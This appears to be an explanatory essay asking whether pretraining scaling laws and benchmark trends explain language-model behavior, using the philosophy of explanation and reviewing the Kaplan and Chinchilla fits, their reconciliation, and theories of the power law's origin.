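# Do Scaling Laws and Benchmark Trends Explain What AI Models Do?

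## What it takes to explain a model's behavior

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Much of what researchers know about these models consists of empirical regularities, which are patterns fitted to measurements. For example, prediction error falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and test scores climb fairly steadily from one year's models to the next. Researchers know far less about the parts inside a model. A mechanistic account describes what each part does and how the parts together produce a behavior. Whether the regularities explain what models do or only describe it depends both on the facts about models and on what counts as an explanation, which philosophers of science have debated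 since the 1940s.

### The basic terms

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The best pet is a", which might be followed by "dog" or "cat". As Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, training typically starts from a network whose parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) have random values. The training program feeds in a passage, checks what probability the network gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this with many passages. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes.

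Loss measures how well the network predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to each correct token, and lower is better. For example, if the text is "The cat sat on the mat", a network that has read "The cat sat" might give 0.5 to "on", then 0.25 to "the", then 0.125 to "mat". The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 4, which means the predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If more training raises the probability of "mat" to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.16 and the perplexity to about 3.2.

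Neither number shows how the network arrived at its probabilities. A network could score well by memorizing passages, by keeping something like a tally of which words follow which, or by building internal structure that tracks what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that language models do all three, often side by side, and stress that the training objective alone determines very little about the method.

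Pretraining produces a network that continues text. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers or works through tasks, a grader scores the results, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. RL optimizes for the grader's score instead of next-token prediction, so a curve fitted to pretraining loss may not apply to it.

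Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might be a thousand exam questions, scored by the percentage a model gets right. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman et al., 2025) argues that benchmarks keep multiplying while nobody can explain which behaviors allow models to complete the tasks.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its parameters, training data or compute. Many of the patterns that link scale to performance are power laws, which have the form y = a·x^k. Formulas for loss often add a floor that the loss cannot fall below at any scale. Taking logarithms of a power law gives log y = log a + k·log x, so its plot on logarithmic axes is a straight line of slope k. If k is −0.05, each tenfold increase in x lowers y by about 11 percent. Much of the appeal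 of power laws is that a straight line is easy to extend. But it is also easy to read too much into one, because many curves that are not power laws look straight over a short range on logarithmic axes.

The central concept in mechanistic explanation is the circuit, a set of connected components inside a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for circuits and the internal quantities they operate on.

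### Kepler's laws and Newton's

Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations to find a power law relating a planet's year to its distance from the sun. A planet's year, in Earth years, equals its average distance from the sun, in multiples of Earth's, raised to the power 3/2. Jupiter, at 5.2 times Earth's distance, takes 11.9 years to orbit the sun. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered a century and a half after Kepler's death, is at 19.2 times Earth's distance and takes 84 years, as the law predicts. So a law found purely by fitting data can correctly predict cases that weren't in the data.

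Isaac Newton derived Kepler's laws, to a close approximation, from general laws of motion and a force of gravity that weakens with the square of the distance. In Newton's version, a planet's year is 2π·√(a³/GM), where a is the size of the orbit, M is the mass of the sun and G is a constant of nature. Unlike Kepler's line, this theory predicts what would happen if the sun or gravity were different. If the sun had four times its mass, a planet on the same orbit would go round in half the time. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, the power for circular orbits would be 2, so the 3/2 is a result of gravity weakening with the square. The planets also pull on one another, so their orbits are only approximately elliptical. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier traced small errors in the predicted path of Uranus to a planet no one had identified, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune about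 one degree from where Le Verrier had calculated it would be.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes a clear example of the same contrast in a neural network. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict orbits. It predicted them accurately, but tests showed that it had not learned the underlying mechanics. The experiment covered one network trained on orbits, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of language models in general.

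### Explaining by deriving from a law

The classic philosophical account of explanation distinguishes Kepler from Newton less sharply. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) holds that explaining an event means deducing a statement of it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. In its opening example, someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before rising. Both movements follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the heat reaches the glass tube before it reaches the mercury.

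Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable, and be true. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. An explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By that standard, "a tire blew out" does not fully explain why a car turned over, because no one could have predicted the accident from that fact alone.

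A scaling law fits this account of explanation fairly well. The fitted curve is the law, the size of the training run is the circumstance, and the loss can be derived from the two. Hempel and Oppenheim might not have called the curve a law, because their strict definition requires a law to have unlimited scope, and the curve comes from particular network designs trained on particular text. But their account has a more serious problem.

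The best-known objection, which philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-meter pole casts a 17.3-meter shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. A scaling law is reversible in the same way. We can estimate the compute used to train a model from its loss, but the loss does not explain the compute.

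Henry Kyburg gave another counterexample. All table salt that someone has cast a spell on dissolves in water, and someone has cast a spell on this salt, therefore it dissolves. The deduction is valid and its premises could all be true, but the spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. Claus Beisbart (2025) concludes from such objections, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, that an explanation must contain no irrelevant information, whichever theory of explanation one prefers.

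Hempel and Oppenheim themselves noted a third difficulty in a footnote. Laws need explaining too, and the natural way to explain them is to deduce them from more general laws, as Newton did with Kepler's. But Kepler's laws also follow from a combination of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law about gases, and that derivation is worthless because it explains Kepler's laws by themselves. Hempel and Oppenheim could not give a rule that accepts Newton's derivation and rejects this one, and they left the problem open. The same problem can arise in research on language models if researchers combine many fitted curves into one larger curve and treat each of the originals as explained.

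Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, concluded that the search for such a rule was hopeless because no laws explain in the sense required. Laws state what happens. Balmer's formula, for example, gives the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, in ten-billionths of a meter, as 3645.6·n²/(n² − 4). For n = 3 it gives 6562, the red line. The formula is accurate, but no one thinks it explains why the lines are where they are. Cummins observed that psychologists mostly call their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to form, and citing the effect to explain why someone heard it only repeats the observation. A theory has to explain effects by showing how the system is built. Much of what is known about language models seems to belong in this class. A curve relating loss to compute, for instance, would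 be an effect that still needs to be explained.

Cummins also argued that either prediction or explanation is possible without the other. Physicists understand how a leaf falls but cannot predict its path, and sailors predicted tides from tables for centuries without understanding them. Cummins overstates the case in saying that Newton's explanation did not improve the tables at all. Since the 1860s, makers of tide tables have taken the periods of the tidal components from the known motions of the moon and sun, and have fitted only the components' sizes and timings to each port's records. In the same way, theory could in principle supply the form of a scaling law, leaving only the coefficients to be fitted to data.

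### What would happen under intervention

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, James Woodward (2000) distinguishes regularities that explain from those that don't. A relationship explains if one could in principle use it for manipulation and control, which means it must correctly predict how one thing would change if someone intervened on another. An intervention on X must change X, must affect Y only through X, and must not be correlated with other causes of Y. A drug trial in which the healthier patients all get the drug violates the last condition.

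In Woodward's barometer example, falling air pressure causes storms and also lowers the barometer, so the reading predicts the storm. If we repeatedly set the dial to a random reading and nail it in place, the correlation between readings and storms disappears. The same test works for a flagpole and its shadow. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lower sun doesn't change the pole.

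Some regularities about language models can be used to work out what would happen if developers changed something. Developers choose the size of a network and the amount of text before they train it, so a set of runs at different sizes comes close to a set of interventions, and the resulting curve can be used to predict what a larger run would have given. Cummins's argument tends to hide this point in favor of scaling laws. A correlation between two benchmarks is much more like the one between a barometer and a storm. Models with high scores on a mathematics test tend to have high scores on a law test, presumably because both depend on the same training. If a developer added the answers to the mathematics test to the training text, that score would jump while the law score should stay about the same. A plot of scores against release date is weaker still, because the date only stands in for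 compute, data, methods and money. Holding a finished model back for a year doesn't change its abilities.

Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it would continue to hold under interventions, and invariance comes in degrees. A relationship that holds only within limits can still explain what happens within them. A spring stretches in proportion to the load until the load is too great, and below that point the proportionality explains why the spring is two centimeters longer with a particular weight on it. For a scaling curve, we therefore need to find out which changes it holds under. It may hold when compute increases but fail when the text or network design changes, or when one component is removed.

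### Mechanisms

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, holds that an explanation must do more than reliably answer questions about inputs and outputs. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes his distinction between phenomenal models, which capture a phenomenon without explaining it, and explanatory models, which identify the entities, activities and organization that produce it. Craver and David Kaplan turned this distinction into a requirement that at least some of the model's variables, and the dependencies among them, correspond to real components and causal relations in the system. An explanation of how a nerve cell fires, for example, describes current flowing through channels in its membrane.

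Two systems can behave the same way and still need different explanations. Cummins gives the example of two machines that multiply, one by the method children learn at school and the other by repeated addition. Both always give the right product, so the explanation "it multiplies by repeated addition" fits the outputs of both but is false of one. Running time, a side effect of the method, distinguishes them. The adding machine takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, while the machine using the school method slows down only as the number of digits grows.

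Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same distinction to set a standard for explanations of neural networks. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's own activity, layer by layer. They also want explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so an explanation of a circuit has to make predictions that could be wrong about what happens when an experimenter alters the circuit.

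In one such experiment, which Beckmann and Queloz review, researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature, a direction in the network's internal activity, that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. The feature can therefore change the model's output. Its effect at ordinary strength is a separate question, since the feature never reaches ten times its maximum in normal use.

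As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat any run and alter anything they like, and still not understand the system. A list of billions of multiplications describes the system completely, but at the wrong level. Researchers usually distinguish the three levels proposed by the vision scientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies all three to language models, with weights and units at the bottom. Mechanistic researchers mostly want to find the procedure, which is still mostly unknown. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing work gives only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities people care about.

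### Explanations that leave the mechanism out

Perhaps it is a mistake to demand mechanisms for some questions. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) argues that certain models explain systems with which they share few features. For example, physicists can simulate a fluid with a lattice gas, in which identical particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few rules. No real fluid has such parts, but the simulation reproduces the large-scale pattern of flow. For Batterman and Rice, the explanation comes from demonstrating that the details in which the systems differ are irrelevant to the behavior they share. Rice's *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that will behave similarly despite physical differences that may be drastic. If the question is why water, air and the lattice gas all flow alike,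 an exact description of water molecules doesn't help, because air contains almost none.

Marc Lange raised three objections to this view. In *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022), McKenna replies that they rest on a misreading, because Lange takes the explanation to tie a special model to one particular system, when it concerns a pattern across many. A mechanist could object differently, since showing that most details do not matter also identifies the few that do. In the lattice gas, these include the conservation of particles and momentum in every collision, which begins to look like a very sparse mechanism. The dispute may be partly about how to use the word "mechanism".

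Networks that differ in size, design and training text often fall on curves of the same general shape. If someone could show why those differences don't affect the shape, the curve and that demonstration would together explain the shared pattern, without describing any circuits. This is the strongest case for explaining language models through their regularities. Without the demonstration, the curve is still worth knowing, but it only records that the differences have not mattered in the runs so far, just as Kepler's laws described the planets' orbits without explaining them.

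### Sorting accounts and testing them

Some of these disagreements disappear once it is clear what each account is meant to explain. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, David Colaço, Russell Poldrack and colleagues make this case about deep neural networks (DNNs) used as models of the brain. They think it is a mistake to ask simply whether the networks explain. Researchers first have to specify what is being explained and what counts as an explanation, and then ask how much explanatory information the model offers, since the answer is rarely all or nothing. A scaling law might explain why one model's loss is lower than another's without helping to explain why either can do long division.

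*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends this sorting to language-model research. It classifies each explanation on four axes. Level of organization is whether the explanation describes units, circuits or whole networks. Mode of analysis is the kind of method used, such as taking a network apart or reasoning from statistical theory. Temporal scope separates explanations of what a trained model does on one prompt from explanations of how months of training made it that way. Scope of generalization ranges from a single model to all models of a type. The paper applies the scheme to in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using material in its prompt, without changing its weights, and to grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to get new examples right long after it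 has memorized its training examples.

On this map a scaling law sits at the level of the whole network, spans many training runs and generalizes widely. A circuit sits lower, usually belongs to one trained model and may generalize hardly at all. They are often answers to different questions, so one need not defeat the other. But two accounts can occupy the same place on the map and one of them be false, which is why a set of tests is useful too. The philosophical positions suggest four:

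1. Did the account get right something nobody had fitted it to?
2. Does it imply what an intervention would change?
3. Does it imply where it will fail?
4. Does it give a reason why the pattern has this form and not another?

Fitting old data is easy, because a curve with enough adjustable terms will pass through almost any set of points. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation must be able to serve as a prediction, and this remains a useful test even though their theory of explanation did not survive. Predicting a new point between the old ones is a weak test, predicting one ten times further out is a stronger test, and publishing the forecast before the result is the strongest. A law can pass without explaining anything, as Kepler's did when it correctly related Uranus's distance from the Sun to its orbital period. Failing does not necessarily mean an explanation is wrong, since we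 understand the physics of a falling leaf but can't predict where it will land.

The second test is Woodward's. When applied to an account of a language model, it is more useful to list the interventions the account covers than to answer yes or no, which leaves out too much. A scaling law may cover adding data and parameters. An account of a circuit should cover removing a component, and a good one should also name behaviors that the removal will not change.

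Fitted curves are usually weakest at predicting where they will stop holding. An engineer who knows what a spring is made of can calculate the load that will ruin it, but someone who knows only the straight-line relation between load and length has to ruin a spring to find out. Kepler's laws likewise couldn't be used to predict when a planet would stray from its ellipse. The problem can be worse with language models. If someone claims that more scale will eventually bring some ability, without giving a size or date, no result can contradict the claim, which is why the scaling hypothesis has been called unfalsifiable.

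Niels Bohr's explanation of Balmer's formula shows what it takes to pass the fourth test. In 1913 he proposed that an electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, proportional to 1/n², and that the atom gives off light when the electron drops to a lower level. The 4 in Balmer's formula is then 2 squared, because all of Balmer's lines come from drops to the second level. Drops to the fourth and fifth levels should produce further series of lines in the infrared, and physicists found both within about a decade. Bohr had no deeper reason for the allowed energies, just as Newton had none for the inverse-square law. Every explanation leaves something unexplained, so an account passes this test if it explains the curve, even if it can't explain its own assumptions. An account of a scaling law would have to explain why loss falls as a power of compute, rather than falling exponentially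 or ceasing to fall, and why the exponent has the value it has.

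## The power law for pretraining loss

The most studied regularity about language models relates pretraining loss to scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. With plenty of data, loss was proportional to 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of size lowered the loss by about 5 percent. With a large model and limited data, loss was proportional to 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Two networks of similar size, one with 6 very wide layers and the other with 48 narrower ones, had losses within 3 percent of each other.

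### Splitting a budget between size and data

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens requires compute C of roughly 6ND. With fixed compute, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go to model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as much text. This advice influenced several of the models that followed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing had 530 billion, and all three trained on 300 billion tokens or fewer.

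Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

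For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, which is about 1.94, or a perplexity of about 7. The floor of 1.69 makes up most of the loss, and increasing the model's size alone could lower the loss by at most 0.083.

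These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusion. It used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of text raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing on a wide range of tasks. This was a fairly demanding test, because the largest model in the fitted data had 16 billion parameters, far fewer than Chinchilla.

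Minimizing L for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND makes the best model size N grow as C^(b/(a+b)), so size and data should grow at about the same rate when a and b are about equal. The formula gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size, and two methods that did not use it gave 0.50 and 0.49. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates Kaplan's rule in absolute numbers. At Chinchilla's budget, that rule gives a very different split of about 800 billion parameters and only 120 billion tokens, for which Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 2.05.

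Kaplan's equations conflict at large scale. With the best split of compute between parameters and text, loss should fall as 1/C^0.050. But if text grows only as C^0.27, the law for limited data allows a fall of just 1/C^0.026. The two curves cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and beyond that point the first law predicts a lower loss than the second allows. Kaplan and colleagues noted this and conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text. Hoffmann's result suggests another explanation. If text grows as C^0.5, the limited-data law gives 1/C^0.048, almost the same as 1/C^0.050, so the conflict probably arose because Kaplan's recommended amount of text was too small.

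### Where the disagreement came from

Both teams studied transformers predicting web text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between 0.73 and 0.50 to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training programs usually raise it during a warmup period and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for every run, so they measured shorter runs before the learning rate came down.

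Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan's team had left out embedding parameters, which convert each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. These are a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's. The number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases too. So in a tiny model that is nearly all embeddings, doubling the total means roughly doubling the width, which multiplies the rest by about eight. If the correct rule is to double the total whenever the text doubles, someone who ignores embeddings will see N grow by a factor of 8, D by 2 and compute by 16. Since 8 is 16^0.75, they will report an exponent of 0.75.

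Real models lie between the extremes, so Pearce and Song generated artificial loss curves from Hoffmann's formula for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. When they analyzed these curves without counting embedding parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In the range Kaplan's team studied, the relation between compute and the best non-embedding size is not a power law, although it looks like one over a limited stretch.

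Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked from more than 900 training runs. They began by imitating Kaplan's settings and then corrected them one at a time. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team had measured 0.88 before adjusting for batch size, the amount of text the network processes between updates. The results for one of their two datasets were:

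| Setting, keeping earlier corrections | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Porian and colleagues reproduced Hoffmann's exponent without lowering the learning rate (last row), which rules out Hoffmann's explanation. The warmup mattered more. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models, so those models had to train for too long just to finish it. This made small models seem to need a lot of text, and large models only a little more.

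The two papers disagree about how much the training settings matter. Pearce and Song found that changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained networks with only two layers and got close to both published results just by including or excluding embeddings. They suggest that the other factors might matter more in deeper networks.

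Hoffmann's formula also had an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published figure, and found that the reported constants fitted them badly. One reason was that Hoffmann's team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The other was that their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and so had stopped too early. The team also reported an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

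The corrected fit is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. For Chinchilla it gives 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or 1.97. This total is within 2 percent of the original fit's, but the data term has fallen by more than half and the floor has risen. The two fits therefore give very different estimates of how much Chinchilla could gain from unlimited text. The original fit also implies an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla.

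### Other things equal

Both laws hold only if other things are equal, and this history shows that using identical settings may not make them equal. Kaplan's team took the natural approach of giving every model the same warmup and mostly the same batch size, but that warmup was a small fraction of a long run and longer than an entire ideal short run. In Woodward's terms, changing the model's size was not a clean intervention, because it also changed how well the settings suited the model, which separately affected the loss.

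So the models need to be equally well tuned, which is different from having identical settings and much harder to check, because nobody can be sure that a better setting doesn't exist. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that finding the best possible training method separately for each size might make the power law in N disappear, because small networks often have the capacity to represent a good solution but fail to learn it. If so, part of the law results from current training methods.

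The best split of compute between model size and training data can also depend on the kind of text, though the evidence is mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same split for ordinary web pages (a size exponent of 0.50) and computer code (0.53). Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work by Bi and others in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text.

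Even the form of the equation is uncertain. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data with a separate curve for each model size. The squared error fell to about a sixth, partly because the new fit had many more adjustable constants, and the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. *Skaling* (2026) keeps a single equation but raises the combined size and data terms to an adjustable power. At the largest current training budgets, its optimal ratio of text to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. Equations that give similar results for the models researchers have trained can therefore give very different predictions outside that range.

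### Theories of where the power law comes from

Kaplan and colleagues compared their relations to the ideal gas law, which links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature whatever its molecules are like. Physicists can derive that law from the motion of molecules, and Kaplan's team hoped their relations could be derived similarly. Researchers have since proposed several derivations.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives a geometric explanation of the power law. Text can vary in a huge number of ways, but perhaps only d independent ways matter for predicting the next token. These define a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold. If a network divides this surface into small cells of side s and fits a flat piece to each, it needs about 1/s^d cells to cover the surface, so a network with N parameters can use cells of side about 1/N^(1/d).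 The gap between a smooth curve and a flat piece is proportional to s². The loss above the floor is proportional to the square of that gap, s⁴, and therefore to 1/N^(4/d). With eight dimensions, halving the side of every cell takes 256 times as many parameters and cuts this loss by a factor of 16.

The theory did well on small networks trained to imitate other networks, where Sharma and Kaplan could control the dimension. For language models, an exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. They treat 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, so the result is consistent with the theory but far from a precise prediction. The gap widens with Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, which implies about 12 dimensions. That exponent is more appropriate because, like the theory, it concerns loss above a floor. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, 2021) extended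 the geometric argument to the amount of training data.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully, 2022) derives a power law from the covariance spectrum of the data, which lists how much of the data's variation lies along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. In natural images, these amounts fall off as a power of their rank. If the amount in the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), and a model with N features captures roughly the N largest amounts, then the error is the sum of the rest, which is proportional to 1/N^a. The model is simple enough to solve exactly, but it is far from a transformer because its features are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how it combines them.

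Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace directions with skills. They suppose that predicting text takes a large number of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. They also suppose that the usefulness of these skills follows a Zipf distribution, like the frequencies of words, so that the k-th most useful skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a). Models learn the most useful skills first. A model that has learned n skills pays a fixed penalty on every token that needs one of the others, so its extra loss is proportional to

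1/(n+1)^(1+a) + 1/(n+2)^(1+a) + 1/(n+3)^(1+a) + …

For large n, this sum is close to 1/(a·n^a). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor is proportional to 1/N^a. Although the network learns each skill suddenly, the curve is smooth because it averages over many skills. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 puzzles with Zipf-distributed frequencies. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law.

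Real language models gave less clear results. In the Pythia family of models, a few tokens became predictable at one model size, but predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several sizes. This could be because most tokens need several skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning may simply be smooth. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, to test whether the group sizes followed the expected power law. They expected a slope of −1.08 and found −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two slopes agree within that uncertainty, but the test was too imprecise to rule out many other slopes.

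The theory predicts that if a model needs to see some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data, b, must be a/(1+a), where a is the exponent for model size. This means b is always smaller than a. The constants Hoffmann's team reported roughly fit this prediction, since a = 0.34 implies b = 0.25 and they found 0.28. But correcting an error in their fit gives a = 0.348, which implies b = 0.26, while the corrected estimate of b is 0.366 with a standard error of about 0.02. The simplest version of the theory therefore seems to be wrong for these models.

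In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore propose that the power law comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so that each feature interferes slightly with the others. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference. If depth increases along with width, N grows as m³, and a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to 1/N^(1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.35. It would be the same however often each feature occurred, so this explanation does not depend on a power law in the data.

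### Predicting the exponent from the text

Most of these theories explain why there is a power law but need the exponent, or something equivalent, as an input. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exponent for training data from two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. At a distance of n tokens, it is proportional to 1/n^β. The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. Given n earlier tokens, the uncertainty about it exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to 1/n^γ.

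A model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than the random noise in measured correlations, which is about 1/√P in a sample of P tokens. Correlations between tokens n apart shrink as 1/n^β, so the greatest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss depends only on how predictable text is with that much context. Substituting that distance for n in 1/n^γ gives a loss above the floor proportional to 1/P^(γ/(2β)).

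Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style models on both, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185, and ten times more text should extend the usable context about 3.7 times. For WikiText, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, so the predicted exponent was 0.141. The measured exponents agreed with these predictions within their uncertainties for all 8 points on the WikiText curve and for up to 10 of the first 12 on the TinyStories curve. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths will fall on a single curve after rescaling by powers of n, and they largely did.

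None of the theory's constants were fitted to the curves it predicts, so this is the best result so far in predicting something nobody had fitted. The theory also gives a reason for the exponent and implies what would change it. For example, text whose correlations faded more slowly should produce a steeper curve. The theory also implies that the law will fail when the usable distance reaches the longest passage the model can read, where the curve should flatten, and in shallow networks, which should do worse because they learn too slowly within that distance.

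The test has some weaknesses. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because there are too many possible contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. This is less worrying because several kinds of model, including some that are not transformers, gave consistent values. The predictions for the two datasets, 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025, are close enough that chance could account for much of the difference. A corpus with very different statistics would be a better test. The plots compare slopes without subtracting a floor, so these exponents are not directly comparable with Hoffmann's b. The usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and read passages of 100,000 or more, and no one has tested the theory at that scale.

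### Many mechanisms, one curve

Most of these theories trace the power law in the loss to some power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain one. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing among the links at each point with equal probability. They checked that neither the network nor the walks contained a power law. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point, and the loss still fell as a power law. The squared error of the power-law fit was about 7 times smaller than that of an exponential fit when they varied the size of the model, and about 24 times smaller when they varied the amount of data.

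Sampling error alone can produce a power law in dataset size, D. Someone who simply counted how often each point followed each other point would have an extra loss proportional to 1/D. The power law in model size has no such easy explanation. The loss can therefore follow a power law without one in the data, although a power law in the data may still produce the curve for real text.

At least five mechanisms lead to a power law, so the shape of the loss curve is not evidence for any particular one. The covariance theory and the skills theory even use the same sum, over directions in one and over skills in the other, so no plot of loss against size could distinguish them. Some of the mechanisms are compatible, however. Superposition concerns the size term in Hoffmann's formula and Cagnetta's theory concerns the data term, so both could be true of the same model.

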